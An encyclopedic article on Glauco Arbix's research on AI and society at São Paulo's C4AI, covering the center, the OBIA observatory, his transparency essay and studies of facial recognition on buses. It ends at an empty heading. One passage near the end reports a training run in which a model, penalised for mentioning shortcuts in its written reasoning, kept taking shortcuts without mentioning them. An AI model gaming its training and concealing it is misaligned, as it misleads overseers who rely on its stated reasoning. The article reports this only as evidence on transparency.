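# Glauco Arbix's work on AI and society at the University of São Paulo's Center for Artificial Intelligence

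## The center, its humanities group and Arbix's role

The Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI) at the University of São Paulo (USP) in Brazil opened in 2020 with money from the university, IBM and the São Paulo Research Foundation (FAPESP), the state's public research funder. Most of its researchers build AI systems, for example to process Portuguese, forecast conditions at sea or diagnose strokes. A smaller group, which the sociologist Glauco Arbix led with João Paulo Veiga, has studied how AI affects work, privacy and public life in Brazil. Arbix's work on the subject includes an essay arguing that ethical AI depends on transparency, studies with colleagues of AI systems in use, and public statements on what universities, companies and lawmakers should do.

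Arbix came to AI from innovation policy. He is a full professor of sociology at USP and, according to C4AI, was president of the federal economic research institute IPEA from 2003 to 2006 and of the federal innovation agency FINEP from 2011 to 2015. While at IPEA he also coordinated a strategy unit that advised Brazil's president, according to BrCris' *Glauco Antonio Truzzi Arbix*, his entry in the national research register. His background in planning and financing research fits the humanities group's program, which covers public policy and professional training as much as ethics.

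### How the center came about

FAPESP and IBM, partners since 2016, agreed at the end of 2018 to set up a joint AI center. ABES, the Brazilian software companies' association, reported that groups of researchers would compete to host it. Proposals were due by 15 April 2019. Four of the five themes in FAPESP's call were technical or industrial: algorithms, reasoning, AI in Portuguese, and applications in fields such as farming and finance. The fifth, "AI for Good", covered how the economic and social benefits of AI could reach more people, countries and enterprises. The funders had therefore made room for social research before USP wrote its proposal. For this research, USP's plan included "a small group of researchers from the humanities", according to FAPESP's summary in its grant record, *Center for Artificial Intelligence*.

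USP won the competition, and the three partners announced the start of operations on 13 October 2020. Alisson (2020), in *Center for Artificial Intelligence supported by FAPESP, IBM and USP starts operating*, reported a budget of R$8 million a year, or about R$40 million over five years, with R$2 million a year each from FAPESP and IBM and R$4 million a year from USP. USP's half came largely in kind, as laboratories, teaching staff, technicians and administrators. FAPESP required any host university to cover salaries and administrative work because the law forbids FAPESP to fund either.

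FAPESP's *Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI)* still lists the first grant's term as August 2020 to July 2025. The grant record now has a later end date, 31 July 2026, so the center's sixth year came from an extension of the same grant. The call allowed up to ten years, with reviews after the second, fourth and seventh, and centers of this type normally run for five years with a possible five more. However, the record shows no second five-year term, and the three other research grants attached to it are for narrower purposes, such as a logic conference in 2026. The record does not show what has paid for the center since August 2026.

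Besides contributing its R$2 million, IBM chose the center's deputy director, as the terms of the call provided. Claudio Pinhanez of IBM Research holds that post, and the director is Fabio Cozman, a professor at USP's engineering school. The two sit with the center's coordinators on an executive committee, which answers to a steering committee and a strategy committee. Three other bodies advise it, one on industry and society, one on diversity and inclusion, and one made up of researchers from abroad and other well-known specialists. Brandão, who was a member of the humanities group, writes that FAPESP's program expects companies to help choose the research topics and use the results, as well as to pay. IBM therefore co-financed a group that had declared the ethics of companies as one of its subjects, though none of this is evidence that IBM steered the researchers' conclusions.

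### The research program and its basic concepts

In an interview with Jornal da USP, Cozman describes AI as the field that tries to reproduce in computers the behavior that people recognize as intelligent. In machine learning, which is part of that field, a program works out its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A neural network is a machine learning model made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network's outputs fit the examples.

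C4AI's founders believed that machine learning would get further if combined with older branches of AI that represent knowledge explicitly and reason over it. They organized the work into "challenges", the first five of which concerned language tools for Brazilian Portuguese, questions about the ocean off Brazil's coast, the diagnosis and treatment of stroke, decisions in food production, and AI's effects on public policy and the future of work. The technical teams faced some of the same problems as the social scientists. In its account of the stroke project, C4AI acknowledges that successful machine learning methods do not satisfactorily explain how they reach a result, and that most health professionals therefore still regard them as black boxes.

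### The AI Humanity group

Arbix and Veiga led the fifth challenge, "AI in Emerging Countries: Public Policies and the Future of Work", or AI Humanity for short. They started from the premise that societies already hand risky decisions to AI systems, such as whom to hire, whom to parole and what illness a patient has, while countries like Brazil lag behind the United States and China in the technology. They concluded that Brazil should catch up quickly, by training professionals and building an industry with the help of public policy. They also concluded that it should work out who is liable when an algorithm does harm, because existing regulation might not cover such cases. These aims can conflict, since liability rules may slow the adoption needed to catch up, and the group's program does not rank them.

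C4AI lists seven goals for the group:

1. Analyze how AI affects the way people look for jobs, the way companies recruit, corporate ethics and the definition of professional qualifications.
2. Identify the new skills that AI demands, and draw up guidelines for training that would soften its effects on employment and inequality.
3. Assess the progress of biometric techniques, such as face recognition, and of the rules Brazil was then writing for them, so as to protect personal data.
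4. Develop the debate on corporate ethics, regulation and self-regulation.
5. Classify Brazilian companies by indicators of corporate ethics and compare the results with international indicators.
6. Analyze how the quality of public-interest information relates to the quality of democracy.
7. Explore how people interact with social robots, and write guidelines for safe and ethical relationships between them.

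The fifth goal would produce a classification of firms that others could check, while success at the fourth, which is only to have a debate, would be hard to measure. Later studies of facial recognition by Arbix and colleagues took up the third goal most directly.

C4AI's *AI Humanity* membership list has sixteen people and gives their institutions but not their disciplines. The members still come from a wide range of fields. Arbix and Alvaro Comin belong to USP's faculty of philosophy, languages and human sciences. Cristina Godoy Bernardo de Oliveira teaches at the university's law school in Ribeirão Preto and Eugenio Bucci at its school of communications and arts, while Eduardo Zancul and Mario Salerno are at the engineering school. Dora Kaufman and Lucia Santaella come from the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, and Carlos Torres Freire from CEBRAP, an independent research institute.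 Another member, Sarajane Peres, later led a technical challenge with Cozman on combining machine learning with reasoning.

Judging by the center's publications, the humanities group was small. FAPESP's record of the grant counts 239 publications, and the titles it lists are overwhelmingly in computer science and engineering. The group was better represented among the principal investigators. Of the thirteen whom FAPESP names beside Cozman, five were on the AI Humanity list: Arbix, Veiga, Oliveira, Santaella and Peres. The grant also paid for scholarships on social subjects, including a master's scholarship to study how drivers and delivery workers see the algorithms that manage them, and a technical training scholarship for work on the regulation and funding of AI in Brazil.

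Arbix also worked with the center's computer scientists, including Cozman and Marcelo Finger, one of the leaders of the Portuguese language project. With other colleagues, they wrote a report on AI in Brazil and the United Kingdom, which the British embassy sponsored in partnership with Brazil's foreign ministry. The report covered the two countries' institutions, laws, research and business use of AI, and ended with ways to deepen cooperation. Arbix's essay on transparency reappeared in *Inteligência Artificial*, a book that the center produced with USP's Institute of Advanced Studies and with Cozman, Plonski and Neri.

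### Arbix's posts at the center

Arbix has held two jobs at C4AI that are easily confused. The first is in humanities research. Besides leading AI Humanity, he is listed as "head of the Humanities Area" in both the national register and FAPESP's profile page, *Glauco Antonio Truzzi Arbix*, which has figures from July 2025. Researchers usually write such biographies themselves and revise them irregularly, so the date shows when FAPESP last updated its data but does not prove that Arbix was still running the group that month.

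Arbix's second job is Impact Coordinator, which gives him a seat on the center's management. The impact team works with companies, startups and governments. It looks for partners, encourages spin-off firms and takes part in discussions of AI policy. The job is close to that of the technology transfer coordinator that FAPESP and IBM had required in their call. They wanted a researcher with experience in managing technology for that post, and Arbix had that experience as a former president of FINEP.

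C4AI's undated leadership page now lists Arbix as Impact Coordinator "on leave" and Veiga as acting in the post. It doesn't give a reason for the leave or a start date. Further down, the same page still lists Arbix, with Pinhanez, as coordinator of innovation and partnerships, so C4AI may have updated only part of it. In December 2025, *Uma IA responsável não emergirá de forma automática* (Pacheco, Freire and Arbix, 2025) presented a new USP chair in responsible AI, created with Google. The article's note on Arbix mentions his professorship, IPEA and FINEP, but no post at C4AI. Newspaper bylines are short, so the omission is only weak evidence about whether he still holds one.

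### From AI Humanity to a national observatory

In June 2022 the humanities researchers joined a federal project, the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Observatory (OBIA). The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation created the observatory, and NIC.br, which administers Brazil's internet domains, leads it. C4AI later renamed the group's line of research OBIA@C4AI, with Oliveira and Veiga as its leaders. Arbix does not lead the line, but FAPESP still lists him as one of the grant's principal investigators.

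The new line kept part of the old purpose. C4AI says the line aims to map, understand and debate the impact of AI in Brazil, and then to extend the analysis to other emerging countries. Its main interests are disinformation, regulation and ethical behavior. The description no longer includes the seven goals, along with their ranking of companies and guidelines for social robots. Work and professional skills, which had been in the title of AI Humanity, are no longer among the listed interests, though the observatory planned to follow the labor market.

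OBIA collects information about AI in Brazil and publishes it for officials, companies and researchers. Its plans took shape over two years. In slides for the ministry, OBIA (2023) set out what it might monitor:

- research output and patents
- skills, the labor market and startups
- the use of AI by industry
- public policy and regulation
- trends in technology and in international negotiations

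The partners at that point were C4AI, São Paulo's state statistics foundation and a federal center for strategic studies. Much of the data comes from Cetic.br, NIC.br's research arm, which has surveyed the use of digital technology in Brazil for more than twenty years. Cetic.br's head, Alexandre Barbosa, says in Índice Latam's *OBIA, the Brazilian AI Observatory* that the indicators fall into four segments: government, health, education and the sectors of the economy.

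The observatory opened to the public at its first seminar, on 4 September 2024. For the following year, Costa (2025), in *Observatório Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (OBIA)*, announced a library of AI documents, in which a language model would extract each text's main points and conclusions, and a hub to connect the country's AI research centers. The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan, the federal government's investment program, includes OBIA under support for regulation and governance. Oliveira and Veiga described the project to academics in Silva, Oliveira and colleagues (2024), *On the Brazilian Observatory for artificial intelligence*, which also compares its methods with those of an observatory at IRCAI, an international AI research center in Slovenia.

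The move changed what the group could contribute, because an observatory supplies regular figures that a university team could hardly gather alone and puts researchers in contact with the people who draft policy. But counting the hospitals that use AI does not show whether patients were better off or who was held responsible for mistakes. Answering those questions requires studies of particular systems, and AI Humanity's original program was written with such studies in mind.

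### C4AI among Brazil's AI centers

C4AI was the first AI center that FAPESP set up, and ten more have followed. FAPESP created the later ten with the science ministry and the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, which brings together government, business, academics and civil society. Alisson (2024) reported in *FAPESP helps set up ten research centers that will focus on applications* that each receives R$1 million a year in public money for up to ten years and the same amount from partner companies, or about R$20 million over the full ten years. C4AI's annual cash budget was twice theirs, at R$4 million from FAPESP and IBM together, before USP's contribution.

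C4AI differs from the ten newer centers more in subject than in funding. The newer centers are spread from Ceará in the northeast to Campinas in São Paulo state, and nearly all focus on a field of application. Four serve industry or energy, and others deal with health, cities, education or cybersecurity. None has the social effects of AI in its title, though their researchers may study such effects within their own fields. The health center in Minas Gerais, for example, plans to teach medical staff and older people about AI. Unlike the newer centers, C4AI has had a standing group for the subject from the beginning. It is also OBIA's partner in building the observatory, while the other centers mainly supply data and research.

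*AI at USP*, a project list from the university's Center for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (CIAAM), includes an "Artificial Intelligence Observatory" run by the sociologist Veridiana Domingos Cordeiro with two postdoctoral researchers. They map Brazilian AI research through publications, patents and funding. The project is separate from OBIA, despite the similar name. The list's entry for C4AI highlights its work on Portuguese and Indigenous languages but doesn't mention the humanities group.

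## The argument that ethical AI depends on transparency

In *A transparência no centro da construção de uma IA ética* (*Transparency at the Heart of Building an Ethical AI*), Arbix (2020) argues that AI will lose the public's trust unless its makers can show how their systems reach decisions. The essay appeared in the journal *Novos Estudos CEBRAP* a few months before C4AI opened. It presents no new data and bases its argument on work by economists, computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers.

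### From technology to responsibility

Arbix begins with the economic concept of a general-purpose technology, which spreads through the whole economy and leads to further inventions, as steam power and electricity did. Following the economists Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, Arbix describes AI as a cluster of such technologies that apply in nearly every sector, prompt innovation wherever firms adopt them, strengthen research and development, and increasingly serve as basic tools of discovery. Arbix therefore thinks AI deserves more attention than most new products. If banks, hospitals and police forces all rely on the same techniques, a flaw in them can hurt people who never chose to use them.

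The next premise, from sociology, is that technologies are social artifacts. People with biases of their own create them amid political pressure, economic conflict and inequality. Arbix infers that algorithms are not neutral, however mathematical they look, because their designers' choices shape what they do.

Deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, makes those choices harder to see. The programmer picks the data and the goal, but the algorithm works out the rules for handling new inputs. Arbix stresses that this happens whether or not people have labeled the training examples. The complexity that makes the network accurate also keeps users, and even its makers, from tracing how it reaches a result. Arbix calls this a glaring dilemma but does not propose giving up neural networks. He notes that many computer scientists see research on transparency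 as a complement to neural networks because the networks work so well.

Arbix argues that the more autonomous an algorithm is, the more responsibility its creators bear, while some researchers conclude the opposite. The reason he gives in the essay is that every society expects this before it will trust the technology. That reason is rather weak, because a public expectation can be unfair. A better reason that fits his premises is that releasing a system whose behavior nobody can fully predict is itself a choice, and a riskier one the more the system does unsupervised. Even that doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the programmer, the company that sells the system and the hospital that buys it.

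The essay's main practical conclusion is that ethical rules should be aimed first at people and institutions and only then at code, because algorithms operate inside organizations, among developers, manufacturers, users and public managers. Arbix adds that calling a machine trustworthy is only a metaphor, since only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

### Opacity, explainability and auditability

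The argument relies largely on three terms. Opacity means that a system is a "black box", giving results without revealing the reasons for them. Explainability, its opposite, means that someone can trace the system's reasoning from its design to the result the user receives. Auditability means that users or public officials can review the system's decisions, test them and correct them when necessary.

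Arbix notes that techniques differ greatly in how far people can trace them. A decision tree for loans might check whether an applicant's income exceeds one threshold, then whether existing debts fall below another, and continue until it reaches an approval or a refusal. Anyone can trace a refusal back along the branch that led to it. A neural network given the same facts passes them through many weighted connections, and no single weight amounts to a reason. Arbix groups Bayesian networks, which represent how likely one fact makes another, with decision trees as traceable. He groups genetic algorithms, which improve solutions by repeated variation and selection, with neural networks. An organization's choice of technique therefore also determines how much it will later be able to explain.

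The essay usually treats explainability and auditability as complementary, but a system can have one without the other. An auditor can submit thousands of loan applications to a black box and discover that it discriminates without learning why. The post *black box auditing is fine* (2024) defends this kind of audit. It appeared on mathbabe, the blog of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, whose book on harmful algorithms Arbix cites. The post dismisses explanations of algorithms as almost always nonsense and recommends testing whether an algorithm harms people. It also objects to combining audits with repairs, as Arbix's definition does, because an auditor who is paid to fix problems has an incentive to find fixable ones.

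### Bias in the goal and in the sample

Arbix's example from finance shows how a designer's values can enter a system before it has processed any data. A lender that wants to automate its decisions must first define "creditworthy". The word could cover everyone who is likely to repay, or only those whose loans will earn a certain margin at an acceptable risk over a workable number of installments, so the choice of definition might determine whether an applicant qualifies. Age, income, gender and schooling can then also influence the result, and the records may reflect past discrimination.

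Cleaner data would not settle what "creditworthy" ought to mean, and a perfect explanation of the neural network would not either, since the network is only optimized for the goal it was given. But the lender can disclose and defend its definition even if the network is opaque. The case therefore supports Arbix's demand for transparent institutions more strongly than the demand for explainable algorithms.

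Arbix also quotes Barocas and colleagues on problems with data. A sample that does not represent the population usually produces systematic errors. Standard tests may miss these errors because they use data from the same flawed sample. Even a representative sample does not guarantee that a model works equally well for everyone.

An invented example shows the last point. Suppose a system assesses 1,000 people, of whom 900 belong to a majority group and 100 to a minority:

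| Group | People | Error rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 5% | 45 |
| Minority | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 7.5% | 75 |

The overall error rate of 7.5% looks low, although the system is wrong six times as often about the minority as about the majority. An unrepresentative test would hide more of this disparity. If only 20 people in a test sample of 1,000 belonged to the minority, the developers would expect 49 errors among the majority and 6 among the minority, or 5.5% overall.

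The average also gives developers a poor incentive. Cutting the majority's error rate from 5% to 4% would prevent nine mistakes, while preventing nine among the minority would require cutting its rate from 30% to 21%. A team that cares only about the total will probably work on the majority. Reporting errors separately for each group would fix this, and it requires knowing who belongs to which group but not how the network works.

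### Ethics codes, policy proposals and Brazilian law

By 2020, companies and governments had published many ethical guidelines for AI. Citing a survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, Arbix sees the beginnings of a consensus on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But he finds the guidelines inadequate, because most have no means of enforcement and they do not always identify the real problem. Their terms are also open to dispute. Philosophers have argued about fairness for centuries, and Arbix thinks it naive or arrogant to suppose that programmers can settle its meaning in an algorithm.

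Arbix also raises a democratic objection, which he takes from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. Legislation involves checks and balances and some public participation, whereas developers and corporate laboratories can settle the ethics of AI among themselves if society pays no attention. Arbix therefore wants more precise standards and better-focused laws. He also wants companies and universities to have expert committees with the authority to stop projects that depart from their institutions' stated ethical commitments.

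For public policy, Arbix turns to the Toronto Declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*. Amnesty International and the digital rights organization Access Now prepared this document and launched it in May 2018, according to Access Now's *The Toronto Declaration* (2018). Arbix suggests that its guidelines would make room for four kinds of policy:

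1. Create forums, national and state, where government, business, academia and civil society can design ways of governing AI.
2. Record, document and debate examples of good ethical practice.
3. Advance the discussion of procedures for reducing ethical risks when developers build AI systems.
4. Encourage ethical training for new AI researchers at every level of education.

Arbix's own proposals are much milder than the Toronto Declaration, the document behind them. The declaration calls on governments to adopt binding measures, assess a system's impact before buying it, audit it regularly and guarantee a remedy to people it harms. It also calls on them not to use unaccountable black boxes where the risk is high, and on companies not to deploy a system if they cannot reduce a serious risk of discrimination. Arbix's four proposals are for dialogue, documentation, discussion and education, so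 the essay's complaint about the enforcement of ethics codes could also be made against them. The committees with power to stop projects would go further, but they would belong to the institutions they supervise. Arbix took up regulation again in later public statements.

Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, already covered part of the problem. Arbix mentions its article 20 as reflecting the European right to information about the logic of automated decisions. Schlottfeldt explains in *Revisão de decisão tomada com base em tratamento automatizado* that the article also lets people request a review of decisions that affect their interests and rest solely on automated processing of their personal data. These include decisions that define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile. Silva and Cruz distinguish this right to review from a right to explanation in the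 article's first paragraph.

Both rights have limits. Under the *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD)* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2018), companies must explain the criteria and procedures behind a decision, but they may protect trade secrets. If a company withholds information on that ground, the national data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. Silva and Silva point out in *A visão dos tribunais sobre a revisão das decisões automatizadas* that lawmakers removed the requirement that a human carry out the review, and that the law does not specify who should. The wording leaves room for one program to review another.

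Article 20 comes close to Arbix's pair of concepts, with explanation in one paragraph and review in another, but it mostly deals with one complaint at a time. A person wrongly refused a loan can ask for a review but cannot tell from a single case that the lender makes six times as many mistakes about one group as about another. Legal scholars also dispute how closely Brazil followed Europe. Maranhão, a law professor at USP, and a co-author argue that the LGPD's rules on automated decisions differ from the European Union's because Brazilian legislators worded the right to review differently.

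### Whether accuracy is enough

Arbix asks whether accuracy could make up for a lack of transparency but leaves the question open, referring readers in a footnote to a fuller treatment by Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. In the short article *In Defense of the Black Box*, published in *Science* in 2019, Holm first observes that people constantly accept human judgments whose origins nobody fully understands. Holm gives three situations in which an opaque system is worth using. In the first, the harm from wrong answers is small compared with the value of right ones, as in targeted advertising. In the second, the system produces the best results available, as when AI helps radiologists detect cancer. In the third, the system gives researchers something new to investigate. For example, a network that learned to diagnose eye disease from retinal images could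 also distinguish men's retinas from women's, a difference no one had noticed.

Arbix partly agrees, conceding that AI may make fewer mistakes than people in several fields, but he treats human supervision as practically mandatory in sensitive areas such as health. Holm also warns that biased systems carry hidden costs and that "best" is partly a matter of judgment.

Suppose that in the invented example human assessors made mistakes in 9% of cases in both groups. The system, at 7.5%, would make fewer mistakes on average, but members of the minority would face an error rate of 30% instead of 9%. Holm's second argument is therefore sound only if the system does better for the people it will be used on. Testing can establish that without any explanation of individual results, so Holm's defense weakens the case for explainability much more than the case for audits. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy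 is not all you need!* that there are still reasons to require explanations.

### Whether AI should have to explain itself

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, rejects a general requirement that AI be explainable. Arbix cites the paper only to support the claim that recognizing a dog is a matter of statistics, not reasoning, and doesn't reply to its main argument.

Robbins holds that certain decisions require an explanation, whoever or whatever makes them. A parent may demand that a child explain hitting a sibling, but not breaking into a dance. Requiring all AI to be explainable would also prohibit useful systems. One of Robbins's examples is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognized them with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. This objection applies less to Arbix than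 to the guidelines Robbins criticizes, because the essay's warning about lost credibility concerns algorithms with a high social impact. But an emergency call also has a high impact, and Arbix offers no test for deciding which systems must be explainable.

Suppose a bank's AI refuses a loan, and the explanation is that the applicant is short and lives in a mostly dark-skinned neighborhood. The explanation is useful only if someone at the bank knows that these grounds are unacceptable and that others, such as income relative to rent, are acceptable. But Robbins argues that a bank that already knows the acceptable grounds can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning. This is the "catch" in Robbins's title, and it leads him to conclude that opaque systems should not make decisions that require an explanation, such as refusing a loan.

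The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a bank may know that income is a legitimate factor and height is not without knowing how much weight to give each legitimate factor. Machine learning could find the weights, and an explanation could reveal whether the system had used a forbidden factor. Still, Robbins's conclusion is stricter than anything Arbix proposes for credit, and it gives a practical use to the essay's contrast between decision trees and neural networks.

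Robbins is more permissive about medicine, arguing that an algorithm that classifies moles as malignant or harmless does not need to be explainable, because a positive result leads only to a biopsy and doctors themselves find such judgments hard to explain. The algorithm in Robbins's example outperformed dermatologists but did badly on patients with dark skin. Robbins attributes the bad results for these patients to poor performance rather than a missing explanation. The invented example shows the same pattern, and separate error rates for each group would reveal it.

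The two authors also differ on who should receive the explanation. For Robbins, it is mainly for the person using the system, such as a doctor or loan officer, so that they can overrule the system. Under Article 20, it goes to the person affected by the decision. In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) includes both, arguing that explanations support the autonomy of the people making decisions and justify the trust of the people affected. Cheon considers explainability a prima facie duty, which holds unless a weightier consideration overrides it. That would suit Arbix's argument better than an absolute requirement, since it could allow an opaque system that saves lives.

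### The 2021 chapter and later progress in AI

Arbix's chapter in the 2021 book edited by Cozman and colleagues repeats the essay almost word for word. Its title opens with a blunter claim, that algorithms are neither intelligent nor ethical but "we" are. The chapter omits the quotation from Barocas and colleagues, the passage on the Toronto Declaration and the four proposals, although Arbix still promises suggestions for a legal framework in the introduction. A few sentences are also more categorical. Arbix writes in the essay that today's AI is still in its infancy when it comes to emotions, thought or self-awareness, but in the chapter that it has little to do with them. The differences may come from the chapter being based on an earlier draft rather than from a change of mind, since at least one sentence that is complete in the journal lacks its verb in the book.

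Both versions state that machine learning systems do not reason and that AI resembling human intelligence is very distant. The first claim is now hard to defend. In October 2026, OpenAI posted manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, then withdrew three of them over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof as correct the next day after several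 independent checks, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Pattern matching may still be part of how such a system works, but it no longer makes sense to contrast it with reasoning. The second claim was too confident, although the proofs don't show that AI can match people at everything or that it is conscious.

Arbix's argument still holds after the correction, because it depends on people being unable to follow the systems, not on the systems being unable to reason. The proofs are an awkward case for it, though. Mathematicians can rely on a result without knowing how the network found it, because a computer has checked every step. No comparable check exists for a loan refusal or a parole decision, where people disagree about the right answer.

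Research on the inside of neural networks has also qualified the essay's description of them as impenetrable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The following month, Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. But an applicant refused a loan needs to know how thousands of neurons combined to produce the refusal, not only what each one represents.

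Many newer systems also write out their reasoning before they answer. This looks like the traceable path that Arbix asked for, but it can mislead. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

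## Studies of AI in use in Brazilian cities and health care

Arbix's essay sets out what institutions should disclose about their algorithms. Members of the AI Humanity group then published three studies, in 2021 and 2022, of how much Brazilian cities disclose about their use of facial recognition on public transport. Rodrigo Brandão, then a doctoral student in sociology at USP, is the first author of all three, while Arbix is an author of only the last.

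Students, older people and people with disabilities may have a personal card that lets them ride without paying, and cities use the cameras to stop anyone else from using it. A camera on the bus photographs the passenger, and software estimates how closely the face matches the photograph on file. If the similarity is too low, the system reports possible fraud. It can mistakenly accept someone who borrowed the card or reject the card's owner. A stricter setting catches more borrowers but also rejects more owners, who may then lose their free travel.

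### The search of city gazettes

In *Reconhecimento facial e viés algorítmico em grandes municípios brasileiros*, Brandão and Oliveira (2021) asked whether Brazilian governments were prepared for the social risks of facial recognition, and expected to find that they were not. This Oliveira is João Lucas Oliveira, a legal scholar at USP, not Cristina Oliveira, who now leads OBIA@C4AI with Veiga.

Their worry about bias came partly from a well-known American study by Buolamwini and Gebru of programs that guess a person's gender. The programs' error rates were about 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The bus cameras are used for a different task, matching a face to a stored photograph, so these figures are a reason to test the cameras but don't show how often they fail.

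The evidence came from official gazettes, in which Brazilian cities publish their laws, decrees and contracts. The two researchers searched the digital gazettes of 13 of the 17 cities with more than a million inhabitants. They left out Salvador, Curitiba, Guarulhos and Maceió, whose gazettes had no word search. The search covered January 2010 to December 2020, with an extension back to 2006 for Rio de Janeiro and later starting dates for cities that digitized later. It turned documents into data in four steps:

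1. Search for "reconhecimento facial" (facial recognition), or for "facial" alone where the search engine could not handle phrases.
2. Discard irrelevant results, such as purchases of face masks, company names and mentions without context.
3. Count documents about the same project as one matter. Several documents on Rio's street lighting partnership, for example, became a single entry.
4. Sort the matters by policy area, then read the laws, decrees and resolutions on transport.

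| City | Documents found | Relevant documents | Separate matters | Transport among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo | 23 | 20 | 9 | Yes |
| Rio de Janeiro | 23 | 22 | 6 | Yes |
| Brasília | 5 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Fortaleza | 10 | 8 | 1 | No |
| Manaus | 25 | 9 | 3 | Yes |
| Recife | 80 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Goiânia | 135 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Belém | 99 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Porto Alegre | 36 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
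| Campinas | 640 | 12 | 2 | Yes |
| São Luís | 442 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| São Gonçalo | 35 | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| Belo Horizonte | 64 | 0 | 0 | No |
| All 13 | 1,617 | 89 | 31 | 9 cities |

The first column mostly reflects how each search engine worked, which is why Campinas has 640 documents and São Paulo 23. The later columns are not strictly comparable either, because a phrase search would miss a decree that referred only to "facial biometrics", a term found in São Gonçalo's law.

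Nine cities had documents about transport, but Brandão and Oliveira compared only seven because those of São Paulo and Brasília were not laws, decrees or resolutions. They judged Campinas, Manaus and Rio better prepared for mistakes. All three set deadlines for appeals and let passengers suspected of fraud finish the journey. Rio's 2019 decree also gave staff basic guidance on working with the system, and Manaus created a commission to hear appeals.

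In São Luís, Porto Alegre, São Gonçalo and Belém, the rules did not make clear whether the passenger could stay on the bus or how officials checked an alert before blocking a card. São Gonçalo's 2018 law contradicted itself by banning biometric identification of older people and of disabled people with reduced mobility, then recommending facial biometrics for those who could not undergo biometric identification.

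The result was therefore more mixed than the researchers had expected, and they replaced their first hypothesis with a narrower one for later work, that cities whose rules mention human review would have better procedures for it. They also warned that a commission like the one in Manaus does not guarantee that anyone corrects biased results, because reviewers are often unprepared to judge whether a system's results are accurate or fair, and their own responses may be biased. A successful appeal also comes only after the passenger has been harmed.

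A gazette shows what a city has ordered or bought, but not whether the cameras are running, how strict their settings are or what the bus company does in situations the law doesn't cover. An empty search also doesn't prove that a city has no system. The gazette search found nothing relevant in Goiânia, yet InternetLab (2023), a Brazilian research center, included the city among fifteen places with facial recognition projects in public schools. The project may have started after 2020, or the gazette search may have missed it. InternetLab found its cases through search engines and news sites, which miss projects nobody reported.

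Records of appeals would be better evidence of errors, though still incomplete. Suppose a city's cameras flag 10,000 frauds in a year, 500 cardholders appeal and 300 win. The city would know of 300 wrongful accusations, but 9,500 cases went unchallenged, so the true number could be anywhere from 300 to 9,800. Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of checks, and testing for bias would require the race and gender of the people checked.

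### Questions to thirty cities

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Transparency and Public Policies* (Brandão, Oliveira and colleagues, 2022) examined whether officials were using the LGPD to make facial recognition on public transport more transparent. The researchers widened the previous study's sample to 30 large municipalities and questioned the cities directly instead of reading what they had published. The paper has eight authors, including Cristina Oliveira, Sarajane Peres and Veiga but not Arbix.

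Brazil's Access to Information Law lets anyone request information from public bodies. Brandão and colleagues used it to send a questionnaire on the LGPD to the agency responsible for transport in each municipality. They did a legal analysis of the answers and used them to build a scale of algorithmic transparency, on which most municipalities rated "Very Low". They concluded that the risk of uncontrolled errors was high, and suggested that Brazilian public administration lacked the knowledge to use algorithmic systems ethically.

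Asking agencies has an advantage over searching gazettes, since an agency has to account for its own practice and can describe procedures that no decree mentions. But a poor answer may mean that the agency has no safeguards, that the official who replied didn't know about them, or that a private operator holds the information. In each case the public is badly informed, so the rating is good evidence about transparency. It is weaker evidence about control of errors, because an operator could test its cameras thoroughly and tell nobody. The researchers also suggest, cautiously, that officials lack the knowledge to use AI ethically, which is an even larger inference.

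### The article with Arbix

*Artificial Intelligence, ethics and public policy* (Brandão and Arbix, 2022) also examines facial recognition on public transport in Brazil's largest cities. It appeared in the *Journal of Service Science and Management* in October 2022. Its subject overlaps with that of the other two studies, but the gazette counts and the "Very Low" ratings come from papers that Arbix did not co-author.

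The journal belongs to Scientific Research Publishing, a Chinese company that the librarian Jeffrey Beall put on his list of predatory publishers, which charge authors but do little to check their work. Acceptance by this publisher is little assurance of quality, so the article's credibility depends on its data and reasoning. The eight-author paper appeared at a stronger venue, the Brazilian Conference on Intelligent Systems, whose proceedings Springer publishes.

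### Disputes over bank loans

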